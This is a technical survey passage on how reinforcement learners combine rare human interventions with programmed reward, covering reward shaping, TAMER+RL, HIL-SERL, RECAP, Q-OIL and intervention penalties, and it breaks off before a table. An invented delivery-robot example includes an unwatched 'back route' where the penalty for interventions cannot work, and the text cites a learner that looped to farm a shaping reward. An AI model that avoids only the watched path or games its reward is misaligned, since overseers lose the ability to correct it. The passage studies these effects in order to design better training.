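# Combining rare human interventions with dense automated reward in reinforcement learning

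## Two kinds of training signal and the problem of combining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, which in most systems a second program computes. Often a person also watches the learner and occasionally rewards it, stops it or takes over the controls. The learner then receives an automated signal, which may arrive at every step, and a human signal, which arrives only when the person acts. The two signals can disagree, so designers have to decide how much the human signal should count and when in training to use it. Researchers have proposed answers based on quite different ideas of the person's role.

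### How a learner uses reward

At each step, the learner uses the information it has, called the state, to pick an action. The action leads to a new state and brings a reward. The learner's rule for picking actions is its policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these terms with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the state is the image on the screen, the actions are the character's moves, and the reward is the score. The game is known to be hard for such learners because points are rare.

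The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete attempt at the task). Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from a given step onwards is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.97, for example, a reward of 10 fifty steps ahead is worth about 2.2 now. Since an action may lead to reward only much later, most learners also keep an estimate of the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state. This estimate is the value function, and engineers often call the part of the system that computes it the critic.

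Methods differ in whose behaviour the value function describes. An on-policy method estimates the return of the policy that is producing the behaviour, including its random moves. An off-policy method can estimate the return of one policy from experience that another policy or a person produced. In a standard textbook example, a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it picks its move at random one time in ten. Q-learning, which is off-policy, updates its estimates as if the learner always took the action with the highest estimated value next. It learns the shortest path, along the edge, where random moves sometimes make the learner fall. Sarsa, which is on-policy, updates from the action the learner takes next, and it learns a longer path away from the edge. This difference matters for human interventions because they are also behaviour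 that the learner's own policy did not choose.

Off-policy methods also have the practical advantage that they can reuse old experience. They store it in a replay buffer and sample from that buffer for each update. Human actions can go into the same buffer.

### Programmed rewards and human signals

An automated reward is dense if it comes at nearly every step and sparse if it comes rarely. In robotics, the automated reward is often sparse. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble shelves and fit a timing belt. The robots received a positive reward for completing the task and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks. A classifier trained on roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure supplied this reward by detecting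 from camera images whether the task was done. The team decided against reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward terms to steer or speed up learning, because it takes a long time to design, has to be redone for each task and is sometimes not feasible.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, give the robot 10 points for success and subtract 0.05 at every other step. This reward is dense in the sense that it arrives at every step, but they reasonably call it sparse. The penalty is the same whatever the robot does, so until the first success the reward doesn't indicate which movements help.

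Human signals come in more forms. A person can give rewards directly, or intervene by overriding or stopping the learner. Some interventions are vetoes, which block an action without showing a better one, and others are corrections, in which the person supplies the action to take instead. A sustained correction amounts to a takeover. Zhang and colleagues' survey also covers choices between two pieces of behaviour, high-level goals, recordings that show a task without the actions behind it, and human attention. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and uses nine dimensions to sort the kinds of feedback found in them. The most important difference when deciding how much weight to give a signal is how much it narrows the choice of action. A correction specifies one action, while a veto only rules one out.

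Human signals are not always rare, either. Luo and colleagues intervene often at the start of training and less as the policy improves. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems of this type still rely on frequent human corrections. It adds a separate model that takes over many of the interventions, which reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Early in such training, the person may well supply more usable information per minute than the programmed reward does.

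### Four places where a human signal can carry weight

A human signal can enter training at four points, and the numbers at these points share no common scale, so a single weight can't describe its influence. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses all four in one system. The robot arm starts from a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations. That policy stays fixed, and the robot learns small adjustments on top of it while an operator stands by with a hand controller.

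One place to combine the two signals is the reward. When the operator intervenes, the system subtracts a penalty from the rewards of the robot's last three actions. The penalty is λ for the most recent action and is multiplied by 0.6 for each step further back. With λ = 0.05, the three penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, or 0.098 in total, and the system applies them to at most two interventions per episode. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 2, so before discounting, the intervention penalties in an episode total at most about 2% of the success reward. The team kept them small so that they would not swamp that reward. On the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes, while a version without the penalty was at 92% when the team ended the run after 30 minutes. Such a small penalty probably helps because it marks the actions that led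 to trouble, which nothing else in the reward does before the episode ends.

A designer can also give human data a larger share of the training samples. Iavorskaia and colleagues keep demonstrations and interventions in a separate buffer and fill half of every batch of 64 samples from it, however few human actions there are. Luo and colleagues also draw equally from two buffers. If the main buffer holds 10,000 steps and the human buffer holds 500, a step in the human buffer is sampled twenty times as often as one in the main buffer. This changes the mix of training data but not the definition of success, since the critic still estimates the value of a human action from the reward that follows.

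Human intervention can distort the learning. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly guiding the robot to success through long interventions, because the critic then overestimates the return. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly objects that existing systems treat all stored steps alike, so when a person rescues an attempt, the wrong steps can get credit for its success.

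A third option is to make the learner copy the person. Iavorskaia and colleagues do this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The term is the squared distance between the robot's action and the human's, multiplied by 0.4, and it treats the human's action as correct whatever reward follows. Its relative weight depends on the size of the critic's estimates, which are also part of the loss and which depend on whether the reward for success is 10 points or 1. This term made the largest difference in the peg task, where the robot reached only 20% success in 30 minutes without it. That comparison covers a single easy task, and every version kept the half share of human data and the operator's ability to override the robot, so it doesn't measure what those two contribute.

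Zhao and colleagues vary the imitation weight by state, making it larger where the operator's actions are more consistent across attempts. When they fixed the weight at 0.5 instead, the robot learned to close a bin just as quickly at first, but its performance dropped later as poor interventions accumulated.

The remaining place to combine the two signals is the action itself. While the operator holds the controls, the policy has no influence on the action. If the system stores nothing from the intervention, the policy is unchanged afterwards. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes human control in general as control over the channels between learner and environment. A person can alter the states the learner observes, the actions that reach the environment, and the rewards that come back. In one of the paper's examples, a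 learner on a grid tries to step into a lava pit that carries a reward of −200. The human blocks the move, leaves the learner where it was, and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. This combines an override with a term in the reward, and the learner receives no sign that either came from a person rather than the environment.

Roboticists have not agreed on where in the training algorithm human interventions are best used. *OHP-RL* (2026) argues that partial imitation weakens the effect of a correction, and proposes using interventions as reference signals that directly shape the policy update, rather than as demonstrations or replay samples.

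### A delivery robot and three routes

A small invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. A delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it arrives, with no discounting, so its return is minus the number of steps. It can take three routes.

| Route | Steps | Programmed return | Where it goes | Human stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | −20 | past a school's front gate | one trip in five |
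| Back | 24 | −24 | past the school's rear gate, which nobody watches | none |
| Long | 32 | −32 | nowhere near the school | none |

A supervisor stands at the front gate and stops the robot on one trip in five. People want the robot to keep away from the school altogether, which means taking the long route. The programmed reward is highest for the short route, by 4 points over the back route and by 12 over the long one. We assume at first that a stop adds no time, so a trip still counts as 20 steps when the supervisor halts the robot and then lets it go on.

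Under that assumption, most ways of giving weight to the supervisor have no effect on what the robot learns. The override controls the robot while it lasts, but the trip returns −20 with or without it. Sampling the stopped trips from the replay buffer ten times as often does not help, because those samples also lead to −20. An imitation loss does not help either, because a veto does not show the robot an alternative; the supervisor would have to guide it along the long route. A penalty in the reward can change the ranking, but the designer must decide how many steps of delay a stop is worth, because the supervisor has not specified this.

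### Helping with the goal or disputing it

Any such figure depends on why the supervisor stopped the robot. The supervisor may know that the pavement ahead is blocked and be helping the robot do what its programmers asked. Or the supervisor may object to the programmed goal, because a penalty per step doesn't capture everything people want from a delivery robot. Positions on weighting therefore differ over whether the human is helping the learner reach the programmed goal or showing that the goal is wrong. The stop alone cannot settle this, because the robot records the same event in both cases.

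Metz and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two lines of research. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person uses prior knowledge to speed up learning, for instance by guiding a learner that is stuck. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became prominent through its use on language models, no reward function is available at the start, and the system estimates one from people's judgements. They add that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste.

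The robot systems described above mostly rely on the programmed goal being right. Zhao and colleagues, for example, expect the critic to make the robot more skilled than its operators, which makes sense only if the reward correctly identifies success. But the programmed goal can be open to doubt even in a simple mechanical task. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to fit a lid into an opening one edge first, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. A policy they trained with Luo and colleagues' method got the lid in every time but followed the required order in only 84% of trials. An operator who stopped the robot in one of the other trials would have been objecting to how it inserted the lid, since the lid went in anyway.

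Researchers have proposed five answers to how a learner should treat the human signal. The first treats it as guidance that helps the learner reach the programmed goal sooner, while the programmed reward remains the measure of success. The second turns each intervention into a penalty of size λ that the learner trades off against its other rewards. The third makes the veto a hard limit that no amount of reward can outweigh. Either a shield (a component outside the learner that replaces unsafe actions before they take effect) or a constraint on the harm or interventions a policy may cause enforces this limit. The fourth treats both the programmed reward and the human signal as evidence, of uneven quality, about a goal that neither fully expresses. The fifth has the learner ignore interventions, so that it learns neither to avoid them nor to seek them, a property known as safe interruptibility.

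## Human feedback as guidance towards the programmed goal

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes the programmed reward as flawless but poor in information, and human feedback as rich in information but flawed. In chess, the programmed reward is typically zero until the game ends, so until then it doesn't separate a good move from a blunder. A human onlooker can judge a move within seconds by foreseeing where it leads, but people also make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. It therefore seems sensible to use the onlooker's feedback as guidance early in training and to rely on the final result later.

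Whatever maximises the programmed reward counts as optimal by definition, so the case for using human feedback only as guidance depends on the designer having written the right reward. That is plausible for many mechanical tasks, where success is easy to check, such as whether a memory card is in its slot. In such tasks, a learner that had to keep copying a person could not become much better than the person, and would keep the person's bad habits. If human signals serve only as guidance, a bad one should do no more than lengthen training.

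### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Adding extra points to the reward can guide a learner, but the learner may then pursue those points instead of the programmed goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal and added a shaping reward that looked reasonable. The program learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for promising states and low for unpromising ones. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the following amount on top of the programmed reward:

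F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these amounts is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state fixes that amount before the learner acts, so every policy's return shifts by the same number and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

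Suppose the delivery robot's engineers express the supervisor's objection as a potential of −100 on the pavement by the school's front gate, which only the short route passes, and 0 everywhere else. With no discounting, the robot loses 100 points when it steps onto that pavement and gets 100 back when it steps off. The short route still has the highest return, at −20 against −24 and −32 for the others. A potential of minus one million would not change this. All three routes start at the same depot and end at the same door, so shaping adds the same amount, Φ(door) − Φ(depot), to each, whatever potentials the engineers choose.

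The potential does influence the robot while it is learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives these shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual rules, because those rules depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same state. The supervisor's −100 is therefore equivalent to a low initial value estimate for the pavement by the gate. The robot may avoid the gate for a while, but after enough trips past it, the estimate will reflect the robot's experience instead.

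The theorem concerns which policy is best, not whether a learner finds it in the time available. Wiewiora warns that when initial estimates are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A robot that explores too little might avoid the gate permanently, but only through lack of practice. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the supervisor's objection has no effect on which route is best. That is how guidance should work if the worry is groundless, but the same guarantee holds if the supervisor is right about the school.

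### Combining approval with reward in TAMER+RL

Knox and Stone ran the early experiments comparing ways to combine human feedback with programmed reward. They started from TAMER, their method for training a learner on human approval alone. A trainer watches the learner and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. From these presses, the system learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s, and the learner takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't look ahead to later rewards, because it assumes that the trainer has already considered the consequences. Its learners improved much faster at first than ordinary reinforcement learners, but many of the ordinary learners later overtook them.

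TAMER+RL was an attempt to get both advantages. In 2010, Knox and Stone took finished approval models from two trainers, one typical and one the best of 19, and tried eight ways of using them to help a Sarsa learner. The task was mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them, with a reward of −1 per step. Four of the methods worked well enough that *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested them again, on both mountain car and cart pole, where the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A number β sets the strength of the human influence.

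A method counted as a full success on a task only if it won four comparisons, beating both the approval model alone and the Sarsa learner alone in total reward over the run and in reward at the end.

| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | adds βĤ to the reward | won 3 of 4 | no significant change from Sarsa alone |
| Q augmentation | adds βĤ to the value estimates, both when choosing actions and when updating | won 3 of 4 | won 4 of 4 |
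| Action biasing | adds βĤ to the value estimates only when choosing actions | won 4 of 4 | won 4 of 4 |
| Control sharing | takes the action Ĥ favours with probability β, otherwise the learner's own | won 4 of 4 | won 4 of 4 |

Action biasing and control sharing also earned more total reward than Q augmentation on both tasks. Methods did better the more directly they changed the choice of action and the less they changed the value updates. Knox and Stone explain that action biasing uses the trainer's opinion to guide the learner to promising states, but the learner updates its estimates from the programmed reward it finds there. Its estimates stay accurate, and it can act on them when the human influence fades. Reward shaping mixes the trainer's opinion into the estimates, so the learner probably has to unlearn part of what it has stored when β shrinks.

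Potential-based shaping is mathematically the safest way to add human advice, but it had the least influence of the eight methods in 2010. To turn approval into a potential, Knox and Stone gave each state the highest approval that any action in it would receive. This throws away the comparison between actions, which they suspect is most of what a trainer's feedback contains.

The starting estimates also mattered. Sarsa on its own did best when its estimates started at zero, which is optimistic in a task where every step loses a point. With human guidance, nearly every method did better from a pessimistic start of about −120. From an optimistic start, trying an action can only lower its estimated value. If the trainer's model steers the learner towards good actions, their estimates fall and the untried bad actions begin to look better.

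Human guidance also raised final performance, as measured by the programmed reward. Most of the combinations that beat Sarsa after 500 episodes still beat it when Sarsa trained for 1,000. A learner can get stuck on a mediocre policy, so human guidance may change the final policy even when the programmed reward is the only measure of success.

Knox and Stone say the approval model provides "guidance but not an objective". To ensure this, they shrink its influence over time. In 2010 they did so by multiplying its weight, β, by 0.98 after every episode. Suppose the delivery robot already knows the true value of its three routes, and an approval model rates the turn towards the front gate at −1 and everything else at 0. With β = 10, action biasing makes the robot compare −30 for the short route, −24 for the back route and −32 for the third, so it takes the back route. After 46 trips, β has dropped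 below 4 and the robot returns to the short route.

In 2012 they made the trainer's influence depend on where the trainer had recently given feedback, because a fixed timetable doesn't suit someone who steps in only now and then. The system divides the states into overlapping regions and keeps a trace between 0 and 1 for each. Feedback raises the traces of the regions the learner is in by up to 0.2 per step, and all traces decay while the trainer is silent. At each step, β equals a constant times a weighted average of the current regions' traces, where each weight is how strongly the current state belongs to that region. With a constant of 100, the value used for action biasing in mountain car, an average trace of 0.9 gives β = 90 and one of 0.05 gives β = 5. The trainer therefore has a strong influence near recently trained states and little elsewhere, and without further feedback that influence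 falls towards zero everywhere.

The learners that used this scheme did better than Sarsa alone in every condition, and even the weakest result was almost twice Sarsa's reward. But there were only three runs per condition, too few for statistical significance, and one of the two researchers was the trainer. The fading is also a drawback when human signals are rare, because the trainer's influence fades in the same way whether the trainer is satisfied or absent. A supervisor who objects to the front gate once a month would have almost no influence by the next objection.

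### Adding the two rewards without fading

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) returned to the simplest combination, adding the person's rating to the programmed reward at every step with equal weight. Participants rated the learner continuously by moving a mouse over a window. The system shifted the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time. After ten minutes the person stopped, and a neural network that had learned to predict the ratings supplied them for another ten minutes.

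The 50 participants had no training in the method. In two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a fleeing opponent, GUIDE achieved success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without human feedback. In a bowling game, all the methods performed about equally. The feedback seems to have helped mainly by improving exploration, since the guided learners soon covered more of the maze than the unguided ones.

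GUIDE's conditions were quite different from those in TAMER+RL, where reward shaping performed weakly, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The maze reward was sparse, with 10 points for success and −1 per step, and humans provided ratings at every step. GUIDE therefore gives evidence about combining frequent human feedback with a sparse reward, but it doesn't show that simply adding feedback to the reward would work with occasional interventions.

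Zhang and colleagues describe their method as an interactive form of reward shaping, but simply adding the human and programmed rewards isn't potential-based shaping, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't cover it. The human part doesn't fade either, because the network keeps supplying feedback after the person leaves. If ratings for energetic searching averaged 1.5 points a step, each extra step of searching would bring a net gain of half a point, and the learner could collect more reward by putting off the treasure. This doesn't seem to have happened in the maze tasks, where an episode lasts at most 15 seconds, but a designer would have to watch for it in a longer task.

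### Corrections as experience in robot training

Roboticists today mostly guide robots by taking over the controls. HIL-SERL (Luo et al., *Science Robotics*, 2025) treats these corrections as extra experience. It keeps a separate buffer of human data, which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and supplies half of every batch. Corrected steps go into both this buffer and the main one, while the robot's own steps go only into the main one.

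The reward for success then determines the value of a correction. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.97. If a correction leads to success 40 steps later, the critic learns to assign it a value of about 0.30. If the robot finds an action from the same position that leads to success in only 20 steps, the critic learns a value of about 0.54 for it, and the policy switches to that action from the human's.

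To test whether this matters, Luo and colleagues trained a second set of robots to imitate the corrections. On most tasks, these robots had the same number of practice episodes and a comparable number of corrections. Averaged over the tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% of trials and imitation in 49.7%. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. On the hardest task, fitting a timing belt with two arms, HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% of trials and imitation in 2%, although training took six hours instead of the usual one to two and a half. These results strongly support letting the reward determine the final behaviour when the reward is right.

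On the three tasks examined more closely, the robots failed every trial when they had neither demonstrations nor corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, they succeeded in 100% of trials at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting a memory card, and none at fitting a car dashboard. Corrections seem to matter most in precise work, where a robot has to react to small errors that demonstrations rarely contain.

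The share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training, without a set schedule, because the operators had less to correct. Human influence on new data faded with it, but the old corrections stayed in the buffer and still filled part of every batch. Later methods give human actions more weight. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, shapes the critic's estimates around the actions people chose, and compares the result with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm.

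The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives corrections more authority. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The company trains it with a method called RECAP. The reward is −1 for each step before the last, then 0 for success or a large negative number for failure, so the value function roughly predicts how many steps remain. The system uses these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after the action than predicted.

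RECAP labels each action according to its advantage. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the others get "Advantage: negative", and the model learns to produce each action given its label. Engineers then run the robot with the positive label, so that it imitates the better actions in its own experience. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever their calculated advantage. Amin and colleagues say that this is reasonable if human experts always provide good corrective actions.

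RECAP uses the programmed reward to evaluate every action except the human's corrections, which it always labels as good. Yet the RECAP paper acknowledges that taking over is disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. It therefore uses corrections to fix large mistakes and relies on the robot's own practice for the rest. But a slow correction still gets the same label as a fast action the robot found itself, so the label doesn't teach the model to prefer the fast one. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid shop robot and keeps this exception, arguing that corrections show the robot how to recover.

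RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It is hard to say how much of this came from corrections. For cardboard boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections, and after two rounds the robots completed twice as many boxes per hour. But when the team trained on T-shirts and shorts without corrections, output still rose by 50%. In another test, a robot that often folded a shirt with the collar the wrong way reached 97% success after two rounds of unaided practice.

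### A bonus for corrected steps

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small bonus to the reward on every step where a person corrects the robot. The bonus is meant to make the robot try the correction, then keep it only if the task reward justifies it. The researchers did not want the robot to trust corrections completely because they had found, in a study of when people intervene, that corrections are often far from the best action available.

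A critic spreads rewards backwards because it estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If corrected steps carry a bonus, the states leading up to them also gain value, and those are the states in which the robot was making the mistake that caused the person to intervene. A single critic would therefore assign extra value to mistakes because corrections follow them.

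A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. It assumes a bonus of 0.1, a reward of 1 for success, and a γ of 0.97, which the team used for its two-armed robots. In a given state, the right action leads to success 20 steps later. After the wrong action, the robot gets stuck, a person steers it for ten steps, and it succeeds after 30 steps. The estimates below apply once the policy has learned to repeat those ten corrected steps.

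| Action | Value from task reward | Bonus carried back | One critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.40 |

With one critic, the mistake looks more than twice as good as the right action. Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics towards different targets:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

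Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state. The task critic never includes the bonus. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of later steps from the task critic, so the bonus can't propagate to earlier states. The policy then learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. In the example, the first corrected action has a task value of 0.41 and an optimistic value of 0.51. The robot will prefer this corrected action to one of its own unless its own action brings success at least eight steps sooner.

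The average bonus for a corrected action also shrinks as the robot repeats it. If the buffer holds ten samples of the action from a person and ninety from the robot, the average bonus is a tenth of the original. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that as interventions become rare, the optimistic critic approaches the task critic and leaves no lasting bias. This holds for the critics, but the full method also includes an imitation term, with a fixed weight of about 0.1, that pulls the policy towards the stored corrections throughout training. Poor corrections could therefore leave some bias.

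Q-OIL would change little for the delivery robot. If the supervisor steered it onto the long route, the bonus for that turn would have to exceed 12 points to outweigh the extra steps, and the bonus would shrink as the robot repeated the turn by itself. If the supervisor only stopped the robot, Q-OIL would have no better action to give a bonus to.

The team tested the two-critic design in a 20-by-20 grid where a noisy expert sometimes took over. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the states the learner visited, and the learner got stuck before reaching the goal. With two, the estimates rose steadily towards the goal and the learner found it. The team then varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks with a simulated person. As the bonus grew, the success rate fell with one critic but stayed stable with two. A designer who uses two critics therefore doesn't have to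 tune the bonus precisely, at least on tasks of this kind.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The other methods included HIL-SERL and RLIF, which penalises the steps before an intervention. HIL-SERL often failed to learn within the available practice, which was at most 10,000 steps on the real robot. These failures suggest that putting corrections in a buffer may be too weak a form of guidance when practice time is short, although HIL-SERL has achieved perfect scores elsewhere. Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the corrections were poor. In simulation with a perfect expert, most methods did well, including imitation.

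The most demanding tests used two-armed robots that already had a trained vision-language-action model. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with a learner that also combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, but without the bonus.

| Task | Trials per method | Full task, Q-OIL | Full task, no bonus | Time under human control, Q-OIL | Time under human control, no bonus |
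|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Both methods improved greatly on the first half of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. They differed in the second half, where the robot had to stretch the pocket open or pour the beans. The gap in the backpack task, fifteen successes against none, is far too large to be luck in the trials. Seven against three in the coffee task is less convincing, since two equally good policies would differ by that much nearly one time in five. The trials also measure only the finished policies. The team reports 17 takeovers for Q-OIL and 36 for the other method in the backpack task, apparently from one training run each, so part of the difference could come from chance in those two runs.

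## Interventions as a penalty in the reward

Guidance can't make the delivery robot give up the short route for good, because the programmed return remains the measure of success. A penalty can. The designer subtracts an amount λ from the reward whenever a person intervenes, so the learner maximises the return computed from

r_t − λy_t

Here r_t is the programmed reward at step t, and y_t is 1 if a person intervenes at that step and 0 otherwise. Deng and colleagues define their robot's objective with the same quantities. The robot should earn a high task return with few interventions, and λ sets how much return it should give up to avoid one intervention.

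### Why charge for interventions

People mostly step in when something is going wrong, so the timing of an intervention can be informative even when the correction is poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that in many tasks it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Its example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late, while a car that is penalized for the intervention learns to avoid the situations that lead to it. A penalty also offsets some of the undeserved credit that a robot's mistakes gain when a person rescues the attempt, a problem that *ReF-HIL* notes too.

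Sometimes the intervention penalty is the learner's only information about a danger. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated drone to fly between obstacles. The programmed reward gave at most 7 points per step, for flying towards the goal at the right speed, and deducted 25 for a collision. But a simulated expert took over before about 95% of collisions, and the team discarded the episodes that still ended in a crash, so the drone never learned from the 25-point deduction. Instead, it lost 5 points for every step under the expert's control. It learned to keep further from obstacles than a drone trained on the programmed reward and its own collisions.

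That drone had also learned to imitate the expert while the expert was in control. In tests without the expert, such drones had no collisions. Drones trained with the penalty but without imitation collided in 42% of tests, compared with 22.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty discouraged them from entering states where the expert would take over, but they never learned what to do in those states.

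Giving this signal doesn't require expert skill, because the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how good the correction is. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, tested this by taking a program that imitated a human driver and replacing a third of its corrections with random actions. A learner that used the penalty without imitating the driver drove 3.6% further on average than before the replacement, while one that also imitated the driver drove 2.1% less far. The differences are small but consistent with the argument. Still, Deng and colleagues note in their follow-up to UniIntervene that systems of this kind generally leave the operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in.

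A penalty lets human judgement change the objective, which is the strongest reason to use one. Intervention penalties add up over an episode instead of cancelling out as potential-based shaping does, so a policy that provokes many interventions gets a lower return however fast it finishes. If the supervisor is right that the robot should keep away from the school, the designer needs a signal that can change the objective.

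### How large λ has to be

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between the short route and the long one, leaving aside the back route, where a penalty has no effect because nobody stops the robot. The supervisor stops it on one short trip in five and never on the long route. The expected returns are

short route: −20 − 0.2λ

long route: −32

The long route is better only if 0.2λ exceeds 12, so λ must exceed 12 / 0.2 = 60. In general, λ must exceed the gain in automated reward from the unwanted behaviour divided by the chance of an intervention. If the supervisor catches only one trip in fifty, λ must exceed 12 / 0.02 = 600.

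The average penalty per short trip has to exceed 12 points in both cases, so λ must be ten times as large for the less attentive supervisor, even though passing the school is no worse than before. A designer who chooses λ therefore has to estimate how often the supervisor will notice the behaviour, as well as how much it matters. Suppose the designer sets λ at 100 for a supervisor who catches one short trip in five. If the supervisor later catches only one in ten, the average penalty falls from 20 points to 10, and the robot goes back to the short route.

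A large λ also magnifies the effect of mistaken stops. At λ = 600, one mistaken stop cancels the 12 points per trip that the robot saves by taking the short route fifty times. If people also stop the robot by mistake on the long route, with probability q, the robot prefers the long route only when (p − q)λ > 12, where p is the probability of a stop on the short route. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, λ has to exceed 1,200. If p = q, no penalty will make the robot prefer the long route.

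*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that uses the same logic. The designer finds the level of risk at which taking the risk and avoiding it have the same expected return, then compares it with the level people find acceptable. At λ = 60, one stop by the delivery robot carries the same penalty as 60 steps of delay, and the designer can ask people whether they consider the two equally bad. Knox and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when designers tune a reward by watching which version trains best. A λ found that way may suit the learning algorithm without reflecting how much people mind an intervention.

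Wu and colleagues chose λ to match the other terms in the reward. Their simulated car gained 10 points for reaching its goal and lost 10 for a crash, so it also lost 10 for an intervention. This is reasonable if the person steps in only when a crash is about to happen. But Wu and colleagues also expect people to intervene when the learner is merely stuck, and they apply the same penalty then.

They applied the penalty only at the first step of a takeover, since the person chooses the actions after that. Wang and colleagues penalized every step under the expert's control, so a takeover of 20 steps lost 100 points and one of five steps lost 25. The effective size of a per-step penalty depends partly on how long the operator holds the controls.

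### Trouble with large, rare penalties

Even if λ is calculated correctly, the training software may remove its effect by clipping rewards. Many programs that learn Atari games clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. The delivery robot already loses 1 point per step. With a penalty of 600, its reward at the step where the supervisor stops it would be −601, which clipping would change to −1, the same as for an ordinary step. Dividing all rewards by 601 instead would preserve their proportions, but the 12-point difference between the routes would shrink to 0.02, which a neural network's estimation errors could easily hide.

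Without clipping or rescaling, a large penalty can disrupt the critic's learning. A critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target computed from the reward. An unexpected penalty of 600 adds 360,000 to this loss and produces a gradient 600 times as large as an error of 1 would. Because the same parameters produce the estimates for all states, one stop can distort the estimated values of places far from the school. The estimates recover over many ordinary trips until the next stop distorts them again.

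Rare interventions are a problem even for a robot that simply averages its returns. For each chance of a stop, the table shows the break-even λ, how much the return of a single short trip varies at that λ, and how many trips it takes before the average is typically within 6 points of the true value.

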